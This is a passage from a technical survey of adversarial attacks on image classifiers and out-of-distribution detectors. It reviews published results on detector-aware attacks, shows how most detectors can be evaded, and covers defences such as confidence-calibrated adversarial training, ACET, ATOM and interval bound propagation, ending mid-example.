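The class regions contain vast numbers of images that resemble no real photograph, as the off-manifold hypothesis predicts, and a detector could in principle reject them. In a simplified model with ellipsoidal regions, Salvatore and colleagues calculate that the squared distance from a random image to the region is about 50 when the region has all 3,072 dimensions and about 500 when it has only a few. A rule that reduced a class region to as few dimensions as the real data would therefore make an attacker move a random image about three times as far.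 But a rule based on features accepts every image whose features resemble those of the training data, and Sabour's results suggest that such images are also easy to reach from almost any starting image.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, also report that adversarial examples are spread widely through the input space. Their examples look very different from the original image but keep its label. Some attackers have a reason to stay near the data even when there is no detector. According to *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), attacks that drift off the manifold exploit quirks of the model the attacker practises on, and then fail against an unknown target. The proposed fix is to pull the attack back towards the data during the search, for example by resizing the image or reducing its colour depth.

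### Ordinary inputs that lie far away

The third premise, that ordinary inputs lie close to the training data, fails for some datasets. Zhang and colleagues studied networks defended by adversarial training, which attacks the training images during training and teaches the network to label the altered images correctly. They measured each test image's average distance, in feature space, to its five nearest training images. Attacks succeeded more often on images that were farther away. CIFAR-10 test images were farther from their training data than handwritten digits were from theirs, and attacks succeeded on 37.9% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 9.7% of the digits.

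Training data is sparse but not absent in blind spots of this kind. The network still labels valid images there correctly, but it does not resist attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about half of CIFAR-10's test images lie in such regions, so a detector strict enough to exclude all of these regions would reject about half of its ordinary inputs.

Their blind-spot attack creates such images on purpose. It replaces a test image $x$, with pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, with $\alpha x+\beta$, which lowers the contrast and can turn the black background grey. An ordinary attack then starts from the new image. The table gives results for handwritten digits and a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. In the last column, the limit on the attack's changes shrinks along with the contrast.

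| Scale $\alpha$ | Shift $\beta$ | Accuracy before attack | Attack success, budget 0.3 | Attack success, budget $0.3\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 93.7% | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

In the last row, white strokes stay at 0.5 and the background rises from −0.5 to −0.2, so no pixel changes by more than 0.3. The new image is therefore still within the range around the original that the network learned to handle, which would explain why accuracy barely drops. But it lies at the edge of that range, and the attack can then move up to another 0.3 beyond it. One could object that this effectively doubles the attack's budget. Zhang and colleagues would answer that a digit on a grey background is still a valid digit, and that a robust network should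 protect it as well as any other.

Zhang and colleagues compared images' distances to the training data before and after lowering the contrast to 0.7 without a shift. The two histograms were too similar to detect the change reliably from distance. This also weakens their own explanation that images are vulnerable because they are far from the training data. The histograms cover only the attack's starting images, so a detector might still catch some of the adversarial examples made from them.

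## Attacks that take the detector into account

A detector can stop every attacker who doesn't know about it and still offer little security. In the two-cluster plane, an attacker unaware of the distance rule ends at (9, 0), which the rule rejects. The rule would therefore get a perfect score on a test made up of such attacks, even though it accepts (2, 0).

Attacks designed without the detector in mind also leave traces that aren't needed to fool the classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined a detector that measured how much an image varies in the directions where the training images vary least. On handwritten digits, adversarial images varied far more in those directions than real ones did, because the attack had slightly changed pixels in the blank border around each digit. Those pixels are almost always exactly zero in real images.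 The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border. On the digits, an attacker could avoid detection by changing an image only in directions where the training data varies.

Carlini and Wagner test detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker is unaware of the detector. The second knows what kind of detector is in use and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The third knows the detector completely.

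*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified, so any later change to the defence requires a new attack. It also recommends counting the defence as having failed on an image if any of several attacks succeeds on it. If one attack works on half of the images and a second works on the other half, accuracy is 50% against each attack alone but zero against an attacker who tries both.

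### Adding the anomaly score to the attack

An attack on the classifier alone looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises a classification loss $L$, which is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. A detector-aware attack adds the anomaly score $s$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta)+\lambda\,s(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon.$$

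The example in the plane shows how the weight affects the search. Let $L$ be the negative logarithm of the classifier's confidence in "right", and let $s$ be the distance to the nearest centre. The detector's threshold is five units. The search starts at (−1, 0) with a budget of 10 and follows the slope of the objective in small steps.

| $\lambda$ | Where the search ends | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
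| 0 | (9, 0) | right | the detector rejects it |
| 0.1 | (2, 0) | right | the attack succeeds |
| 1.5 | (−0.55, 0) | left | the label has not changed |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | left | the label has not changed |

If $\lambda$ is too small, the attack fools the classifier but not the detector. When $\lambda$ is too large, the resulting input looks ordinary to the detector, but the classifier still labels it correctly. With $\lambda=3$, the point moves backwards, to the centre of its own class.

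The two attacks with large $\lambda$ fail because the search doesn't reach the minimum of the objective. For both weights that minimum is at (2, 0), where the loss is 0.02 and the distance is zero. The search starts near the left-hand centre, and each step to the right at first makes the point less like the training data. An attacker can avoid this problem by ignoring the detector at first. A search that starts from (9, 0), where the label is already wrong, reaches (2, 0) even with $\lambda=3$.

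The right weight also depends on the scales of the detector's score and the classification loss. A squared Mahalanobis distance can be in the hundreds while the classification loss is below 1, so a weight of 1 may be far too large. Attackers usually try a range of weights, so an evaluation with only one weight may underestimate what they can do.

### From a density term to ten detectors

The extra term is older than most of the detectors it now defeats. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues had the attacker minimise

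$$g(x)-\lambda\,\hat p(x\mid\text{legitimate}),$$

where $g$ is the classifier's score for the malicious class and $\hat p$ is a kernel density estimate built from legitimate examples. They added the density term to help the search. An attack that follows $g$ alone can drift into an empty region and stall where the slope is nearly zero, and the density term pulls it back towards real legitimate examples. The same term suits an attacker who faces a detector that rejects inputs of low density.

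Carlini and Wagner applied attacks that take the detector into account to ten detectors from seven papers. Even against an attacker unaware of the detector, six were significantly less effective than previously believed. Against an attacker fully informed about the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two were effective only on simple data.

One of the ten, due to Feinman and colleagues, used a kernel density estimate on the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10 it failed without any special effort from the attacker, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the photographs they came from. On handwritten digits it did detect unaware attacks, so Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the attack:

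$$\max\big(-\log\hat p(x')-m,\ 0\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image and $m$ is the median of $-\log\hat p$ over the training images. The penalty disappears once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images, so the search stops trying to make it more typical. A threshold strict enough to reject the finished image would also reject about half of the training data. The search first found an image that fooled the classifier, then adjusted this image until the detector accepted it too.

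The attack succeeded but needed larger changes to the image. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest change that works, so they judge a detector by how much it increases the average size of that change, measured as Euclidean distance in pixel space.

| Detector | Data | Average change, no detector | Average change, with detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | digits | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
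| Separate network trained on adversarial examples | digits | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Network attached to the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Variation under random dropout | digits | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Kernel density | digits | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |

The detectors in the top two rows caught about 98% of unaware attacks on the digits, but an informed attacker could evade them with only 10% to 13% more distortion. The density detector did best on the digits. Carlini and Wagner suspect this is because it is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier on a network's features, much like an SVM with a radial kernel, which earlier work had found to be a good defence for this data set.

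The dropout detector switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the outputs vary. It can look secure if the attack's objective is poorly chosen. When Carlini and Wagner first combined this variation and the classifier's scores in a single objective, the detector still caught 60% of the attacks, because the two quantities differed so much in scale that no weight suited both. They then attacked several copies of the network at once, each with different parts switched off, so that all the copies gave the same wrong label. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

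### Matching a real image

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some test against an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the defences they examined from leading machine-learning conferences. They argue that the original tests were incomplete, and that designers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

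One of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd*, is a statistical test on the logits. It does not measure distance from the training data directly, but like an anomaly score it rejects inputs with unusual values. The test adds random noise $\eta$ to an image and checks whether the gap between the predicted class $y$ and any other class $i$ closes. Its score is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathbb E_\eta\big[z_i(x+\eta)-z_y(x+\eta)\big]+\big[z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big]$$

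The left-hand part is large if noise often changes the label, and the right-hand part is large if the network is very confident about the original image. Standard attacks can be detected through one part or the other. An attack that maximises confidence produces images with abnormally high confidence, while one that makes the smallest possible change produces images right beside the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the label.

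Tramèr and colleagues avoided both extremes by copying a real image. They chose an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimised

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|^2.$$

This is the feature-copying attack of Sabour and colleagues, applied to the logits. It needs no anomaly term and no $\lambda$ to tune, because an image with the logits of an ordinary photograph also has that photograph's confidence. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. The rate fell to 17% against the copying attack, and to 0% when the attack also averaged over the random noise, which is below the rate at which the test falsely rejected real photographs.

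The thirteen defences also included a density-based one. For each class, its generative classifier encodes the image into a random code, rebuilds the image from that code, and combines the reconstruction error with three other terms into a score. The defence also rejects images whose class probabilities are unusual. In the designers' own tests, accuracy stayed above zero even when attacks could change each pixel of a digit by half of its range. That should have aroused suspicion, because changes that large can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square.

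A very simple attack by Tramèr and colleagues did better. It tried random changes over and over, and after a few thousand trials accuracy on the digits was below 50%. The attack worked because the classifier's scores were noisy. When the researchers submitted an unaltered test image repeatedly, the classifier got it wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong. Drawing more random codes per image fixes this flaw, but each classification then takes more computation.

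### Starting from a foreign image

These attacks all start from an ordinary input. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, started instead from images outside the training distribution. Their attacker wants such an image to receive a particular label with high confidence, for example to have a custom logo classified as a traffic sign. An OOD detector is supposed to reject the image, so the attack makes small changes to it until the detector accepts it.

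Two detectors were tested on networks trained on CIFAR-10. One, ODIN, divides the logits by a large constant and slightly adjusts the input before it measures confidence. The other is a network trained on synthetic images near the class boundaries to spread its confidence evenly over the classes when an input is unfamiliar. Both reject inputs with low confidence, so a search that raises confidence in the chosen class fools the classifier and the detector together, and the attack needs no separate anomaly term.

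The table gives the miss rates for the attacked images. The budgets are limits on the change to each pixel, on the 0–255 scale.

| Starting images | ODIN, budget 8 | ODIN, budget 16 | Calibrated network, budget 8 | Calibrated network, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
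| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

Without the attack, ODIN had caught more than 78% of the images from every foreign source. The calibrated network withstood the attack much better, and a larger budget hardly helped the attacker. One attack setting is not enough to tell whether the network is really robust or the attacker's search got stuck. The near-zero figures for ODIN on random noise depended on the network, so they are not evidence that noise is a harmless starting point.

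Attacks that start from inputs unlike the training data also weaken defences that have no detector. Against a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, attacks produced the attacker's chosen label 22.9% of the time when they started from CIFAR-10 images and 87.9% of the time when they started from random noise. Adversarial training protects inputs near the training images, but an attacker who can submit any input can start elsewhere.

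### Unrecognisable images with the correct label

Both of those detectors rely on confidence, but distance in feature space might work better. Borji compared the two kinds of score on attacks like those of Nie and colleagues, which change an image by at least a set amount without changing the network's correct label, as ordinary evasion would. The result may be coloured static that a network still labels "horse" with nearly 100% confidence. In a pilot study, five participants recognised 85% of the original CIFAR-10 images but about 8% of the most heavily altered ones.

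The system confidently gives the correct label to an image in which a person could no longer identify anything. The attacker has not caused an error in the usual sense, but the defence has failed, because distance rejection is meant to prevent confident answers about such images.

With thresholds set on held-out data for a false rejection rate of 5%, softmax confidence and energy flagged none of these images on a ResNet-18, a convolutional network. Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them, even at the smallest change tested. It also flagged 70% of real house-number photographs and 98% of ordinary adversarial examples, while softmax confidence flagged 53% of the photographs and 0% of the adversarial examples.

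Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance, weighted by $\lambda$, to the attack's objective. The altered images stayed about 12 units from the originals in pixel space. The detector had previously caught every image altered by that much. "Success" in the table means the network kept the correct label.

| $\lambda$ | Success | Flagged by Mahalanobis distance | Flagged by a detector fitted on separate data | Flagged by softmax confidence |
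|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

A penalty weight of 0.001 was enough to reduce detection from 100% to zero without making the attack less effective. The detector in the fourth column used different data from the one under attack, so an attacker can evade a Mahalanobis detector without knowing its exact parameters. Larger weights eventually spoil the attack, as in the plane. At $\lambda=1$ the network still gives the correct label about 10% of the time, roughly what random guessing among ten classes would achieve.

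Other feature-distance detectors did no better. A version with a separate covariance for each class flagged 95% of the images when the attack ignored distance and none when the attack took distance into account, even though the attack targeted only the shared-covariance version. A nearest-neighbour detector that compared the directions of feature vectors flagged none in either case. The per-class version had at first seemed to resist the attack completely, but its threshold came from the data used to fit it, and it was rejecting 77% of ordinary images.

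The advantage of Mahalanobis distance over confidence was also much smaller on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. For changes of size 1 to 16, Mahalanobis distance flagged between 1% and 50% of the altered images, compared with 100% at every size on the ResNet-18. With the change held at about 12 units, a penalty of 0.001 reduced detection from 43% to zero without reducing the attack's success. Borji trained this small transformer from scratch to an accuracy of 83%, so a large pretrained one might behave differently.

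Keeping the correct label probably makes evasion easier. In an ordinary attack, the attacker has to move the features out of one class's region and well into another's. Here the features start in the right region, and the attacker only has to keep them there while changing the pixels. The zeros in the table therefore show how readily an attacker can control feature distance, but not how hard it is to evade the same detector while forcing a wrong label. Borji also reports human recognition only for images made without the penalty, and the penalty might make an image somewhat easier to recognise.

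### Evading three signals at once

Gursoy and Mansard supply the missing case, a detector-aware attack that forces a wrong label, using large networks trained on ImageNet. Their detector, TriScore, combines three signals: the energy after subtracting each class's average logit, an estimate of how small a change in the late features would alter the decision, and how much the output changes when the system flips or crops the image. They chose these signals hoping that an attack that preserves one would disturb another.

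TriScore had the highest average AUROC of 16 detectors on all four networks, between 0.62 and 0.72, against ten attacks that ignored the detector. Gursoy and Mansard then attacked it with full knowledge. Their attack raised the classification loss for the true label while lowering the TriScore, and could change each pixel by at most 4 out of 255. To make $\lambda$ comparable across networks, they rescaled the gradients of both terms to the same length before adding them. The table gives the share of 2,000 images per network that were misclassified and undetected at a 5% false rejection rate.

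| Network | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.25$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ | $\lambda=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

At the best weight $\lambda$ for each network, between 86% and 99% of the images got through. On Swin-T, a test without the anomaly term would have found that only 16% did, and a test with only $\lambda=4$ would have found similar protection. On two of the other networks, an evaluator who tried only $\lambda=4$ would have concluded that knowing about the detector makes the attacker much weaker.

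The unaware attack, with $\lambda=0$, is also an unreliable baseline. When Gursoy and Mansard pooled their ten standard attacks, TriScore detected only 6% to 13% of the images at the same false rejection rate, depending on the network. Its apparent protection on Swin-T therefore came from the choice of unaware attack, which left stronger traces than most.

The images made to evade TriScore also evaded detectors that the attack had not targeted. Energy, softmax confidence and three similar scores missed at least 99% of them. Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore does not withstand attackers who take it into account, and they claim robustness only against attackers who ignore it.

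### Does rejection at least make attacks harder?

A detector that can't stop every attack can still be useful if it forces the attacker to make larger changes. On handwritten digits, the density detector nearly doubled the average change, to a size at which Carlini and Wagner say people begin to notice that something is wrong with the image. Deep Neural Rejection also kept accuracy higher in tests where the attacker knew the defence but was limited to moderate changes.

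The benefit is much smaller on photographs. None of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested forced a visible change to CIFAR-10 images. The best, based on dropout, increased the necessary change about fivefold, but the original change was so small that the larger one was still imperceptible. The attacks on TriScore and on *The Odds are Odd* succeeded with changes limited to 4 and 8 out of 255. Forcing a larger change also helps only if something limits how much the attacker can change, such as the need for a picture to look innocent to a human viewer. An attacker who can submit arbitrary images may have no such limit.

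### Keeping the detector secret

Another reply is that real attackers rarely know everything about a system, so a defence that fails against a fully informed attacker might still hold against a weaker one. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines this possibility by testing nine defences against adaptive attackers who cannot look inside the model.

In Carlini and Wagner's experiments on the digits, hiding the classifier made the attack considerably harder, but adding a hidden detector made little further difference. When the attacker had to work on a substitute classifier trained on different data, the average change needed to fool an undefended network rose from 2.05 to 5.1. Adding a detector with an extra class for adversarial examples, also hidden, raised it only to 5.3, and the attack still succeeded 98% of the time. Against the density detector, an attacker with just 5% of the training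 data built a private copy of the density estimate and needed no larger a change than a fully informed attacker. Borji's result for a detector fitted on separate data supports the same conclusion.

These attackers knew which type of detector they faced, and in the density experiment they also had the classifier. An attacker who has to guess the type is worse off, though the images that evaded TriScore also evaded five other scores.

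Attacks developed on a substitute model are often weak against the real one, which can make secrecy look more protective than it is. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best of these attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, because two networks with the same design can have quite different internal representations. An attacker who can query the real system can instead use attacks that need only the final label for each query. With enough queries, these can do as well as attacks that use the network's gradients. Limiting the number of queries might therefore protect a system better than keeping its detector secret.

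### Combining detectors

An input that fools one detector might not fool a second one that uses different information. Borji's experiments offer some support for this, since a similar detector on an earlier layer still flagged 22% of the images when the attack targeted only Mahalanobis distance in the last hidden layer. But when the attack's objective included both distances, neither detector flagged any images. TriScore, which uses three signals chosen to complement one another, gave much the same result.

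Each extra detector also adds false rejections. Suppose a system rejects an input whenever any of ten independent detectors flags it. To keep the total false rejection rate at 5%, each detector can reject only about 0.5% of ordinary inputs, so each needs a looser threshold. The version of *The Odds are Odd* with ten sources of noise took far more computation than the version with one, and it caught 10% of the logit-copying attacks where the simpler version caught 17%. Carlini and Wagner found an extreme case, a detector that chained together one classifier per layer and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. When they trained it to recognise a strong attack, it rejected 92% of ordinary digits and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

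Gursoy and Mansard suggest that future detectors could combine their signals using random or non-differentiable rules, so that attackers have no usable slope to follow. Similar ideas have fared poorly. *k-Winners Take All*, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, deliberately made the network's output jump at tiny changes to the input, so that its slopes were useless to attackers. Its designers claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack when it was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slopes at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Randomness has fared somewhat better, since the dropout detector was the only one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken.

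Detection looks more promising when the classifier's features are hard to move. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that attackers have trouble giving one image the logits of another on adversarially trained networks. They expect their copying attack to fail on these networks, but leave open whether a different attack would succeed. Borji's attack evaded Mahalanobis distance on such a network, but it only had to preserve the correct label. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training has held up in practice, but it scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other kinds of attack, and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

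## Training detectors against worst-case inputs

Most detectors are fitted to ordinary data, and the scoring formula alone determines the anomaly score of any other input. An attacker searches those other inputs for ones that happen to score low. A designer can run the same search during training, with the aim of giving low scores to the training data and high scores to every input the system should reject, including all inputs in its neighbourhood.

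A detector can reject an OOD input and still accept others near it, as the distance rule in the two-cluster plane shows. With a threshold of five units, the rule rejects an OOD input at (9, 0). An attacker who can move the input by three units brings it to (6, 0), four units from the nearest centre, and the rule accepts it. The rule withstands every change of size $\varepsilon$ only if OOD inputs lie more than $5+\varepsilon$ units from both centres.

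### The training objective

Most of the methods below minimise some version of

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\;+\;\kappa\,\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ \max_{\|u-z_j\|\le\varepsilon}R\big(f_\theta(u)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The left-hand sum is the usual classification loss on $N$ ordinary examples. The system should reject inputs around the points $z_j$, and $R$ is a penalty for accepting them, such as the logarithm of the network's highest class confidence. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the input $u$ within $\varepsilon$ of $z_j$ that the network accepts most readily. The outer minimum represents the designer, who adjusts the weights to lower the penalty even for that input. The constant $\kappa$ sets the importance of rejection relative to accuracy.

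Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Training usually approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a small step that increases $R$, moves the result back into the allowed neighbourhood if it has left, and repeats this tens of times. The search finds a bad input but not necessarily the worst one. A network can therefore do well in training because the search gets stuck, and an attacker with a better search will still evade it.

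The points $z_j$ can be OOD images or ordinary training images. Using training images creates a conflict, because the left-hand sum trains the model to answer confidently at $x_i$ while the right-hand sum trains it to reject inputs all around $x_i$. Methods that use training images therefore need a rule for how quickly confidence should fall as the change to the image grows.

### Rejecting altered ordinary images

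Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed an early rule in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*. They gave the classifier an extra label, NULL, and trained it to assign more probability to NULL the more an attack had changed the image. To set the target probability for NULL, they attacked a set of validation images and used the share misclassified at each size of change. For example, if that share is 0.6 for some size of change, and the target for the true digit on an unaltered image is 0.9, the altered image gets a target of 0.6 for NULL, 0.36 for the true digit and 0.04 for the other nine digits together.

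The method barely changed accuracy, which rose from 99.35% to 99.46% on handwritten digits and fell from 97.77% to 97.37% on German traffic signs. None of the attacks on the digits succeeded, and fewer than 10% of those on the signs did. But these attackers optimized their adversarial examples against a substitute network, not the defended one. A similar detector with an extra class did little to hinder Carlini and Wagner, who attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked.

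Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, kept the original labels and let confidence do the rejecting. Ordinary adversarial training demands high confidence in the true label up to a distance $\varepsilon$ and says nothing about what lies beyond, so attackers often succeed just outside. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) has the network spread its confidence evenly over the $K$ classes by the time the change reaches $\varepsilon$, in the hope that it will continue to do so farther out. The target for an image changed by $\delta$ is

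$$\lambda\cdot(\text{true label})+(1-\lambda)\cdot\frac1K,\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{10},$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. Half of each training batch consists of unaltered images. The other half comes from an attack that maximises confidence in any wrong class, which is also what an attacker needs in order to pass the confidence threshold.

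The table compares CCAT with adversarial training when each is allowed to reject 1% of correctly classified ordinary images. The networks trained only on the kind of attack in the top row. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. Entries are error rates on accepted images, except in the bottom row, which gives the share of noise images accepted.

| Attack | House numbers, adversarial training | House numbers, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
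|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Euclidean distance up to 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Any change to 10 pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Start from random noise | 86.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

CCAT generalised much better to unfamiliar attacks than adversarial training did, and it lost less accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, its error on these images before any rejection was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for normal training.

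On images of house numbers, the most successful single run of an attack produced an error rate of 23.6%, while taking the worst result for each image over 84 runs gave 39.1%. Stutz and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that CCAT is harder to attack. The gap is worrying, though, because it would also appear if every search kept getting stuck in a different place.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, later tested CCAT with stronger attacks. On images of house numbers, they found error rates of 54.7% and 94.5%, compared with the 39.1% and 53.1% originally reported at about the same two limits on pixel changes. Their measure also counts rejected ordinary images as errors, but that can explain only a few percentage points of the difference.

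### What a rejection costs

Both NULL labelling and CCAT treat the rejection of an altered image as a success. In *ATRO*, Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) instead trained a classifier $f$ and a separate rejection function $r$ together, with a loss of 1 for an accepted wrong answer and $c$ for any rejection. The inner maximisation uses this combined loss, so the simulated attacker can raise it by causing either an error or a rejection. With two classes, $c$ has to lie between 0 and ½. At 0, rejecting every input would incur no loss, and at ½, a random guess would have the same expected loss as a rejection.

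With $c=0.3$, they trained networks to tell aeroplanes from everything else in CIFAR-10. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, the adversarially trained network had an error rate of 16.7%, compared with 32.7% for a network with the same reject option but no adversarial training. Adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered images only from 3.8% to 4.0%. However, both networks rejected only about 4% of the attacked images, so most of the gain must have come from adversarial training and not from the reject option. And if the test used the standard test set, where one image in ten is an aeroplane, always answering "not an aeroplane" would have given an error rate of only 10%.

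Chen and colleagues let the charge depend on the size of the change. Rejecting a stop sign with a speck of dirt on it is a failure, while rejecting one that somebody has half repainted is sensible. Their total robust loss is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max\big(\mathbf 1\{f(x')\text{ is a wrong label}\},\ \mathbf 1\{f(x')\text{ is a rejection}\}\cdot\ell(\|x'-x\|)\big)\Big],$$

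where $\ell$ starts at 1 for an unaltered image and never rises as the change grows. CCAT does terribly by this standard. For 99.3% of test digits, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel was enough to make it reject. The training target makes that unsurprising. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, a change of 0.02 already lowers the target confidence in the true label to 55%.

Their own defence rejects an input if a short search in a very small neighbourhood finds a different label, which means the input is close to the classifier's boundary. Suppose the system rejects points in the plane within one unit of the line $x_1=0$, and the attacker can move a point by up to 4 units. A right-class point at (3, 0) keeps its correct label under any change smaller than 2. A change of 4 can take it only as far as (−1, 0), the far edge of the strip, so the system never gives it the wrong label. Without the strip, any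 change larger than 3 could flip the label. The drawback is that the system may now reject the point after a change between 2 and 3, when the plain classifier would still have labelled it correctly.

The table gives the total robust loss at the budgets used in training, 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. "Small rejections charged" means that rejecting an input changed by up to a tenth of the budget counts as a full error.

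| Method | Digits, altered images rejected free | Digits, small rejections charged | CIFAR-10, altered images rejected free | CIFAR-10, small rejections charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, reject if confidence is low | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| CCAT | 0.168 | 1.000 | 0.723 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial training, reject if near the boundary | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.433 | 0.433 |

Chen and colleagues used some attacks that pushed slightly altered images into rejection and others that searched for a wrong label that would pass the neighbourhood check. Even the best defence failed on more than 40% of CIFAR-10 images. Like Chow's rule, it accepts inputs in blind spots far from the boundary, such as (6, 12).

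### Low confidence around OOD images

Covering the empty regions requires training points there. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become overconfident far from the data, then proposed adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), in which the $z_j$ are noise images. Half are training images with their pixels shuffled and half are uniform noise, and all are blurred to add some large-scale structure. Noise images almost never contain a real member of a class, so low confidence around them should not conflict with the classification loss. Without the inner maximum, a network trained for low confidence on the noise images alone was still highly confident about other images close by.

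Later methods replaced the noise with large collections of photographs. Outlier Exposure, a popular method, trains for low confidence on the photographs but does not search around them for worst-case inputs. *ATOM* (2020) adds this search and starts it from the OOD images closest to the detector's current boundary, aiming to leave a margin that altered images cannot cross. Most randomly drawn OOD images are easy to recognise, so training on them does little to improve the boundary. In the plane, for example, a training point at (50, 50) does nothing to stop the detector accepting (8, 0).

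How well this works is hard to say because the results disagree. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET separated ordinary images from attacked images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.880, against 0.037 for Outlier Exposure. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) retrained ACET with a different network, code and set of out-of-distribution photographs. Under attacks of the same size, 0.01 per pixel, ACET's AUROC was 0.046 and ATOM's was 0.241. The published ACET and ATOM models were also much less robust than earlier tests had suggested.

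Meinke and colleagues found that this type of training gives inconsistent results and sometimes almost no robustness. It is also hard to test, because a network that gives the same low confidence all around an OOD image has a gradient of exactly zero there, so a gradient search has no direction to follow. They therefore had to start the search from several different points, including a lower-contrast version of the image, and add an attack that uses no gradients.

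### Interval bound propagation

A proof avoids the question of whether the attack was good enough. Interval bound propagation replaces the search with an upper limit that no input in the neighbourhood can exceed. It starts with an interval for each input value and pushes the intervals through the network one layer at a time:

$$\overline h=\sigma\big(W_+\overline x+W_-\underline x+b\big),\qquad \underline h=\sigma\big(W_+\underline x+W_-\overline x+b\big).$$

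Bars above and below mark the upper and lower ends of the intervals. $W_+$ contains the layer's positive weights, $W_-$ its negative weights, and $b$ its constants, and $\sigma$ is the ReLU function. A positive weight maps the upper end of an interval to the upper end of the next one, and a negative weight swaps the ends.

Take a detector with two inputs and two neurons:

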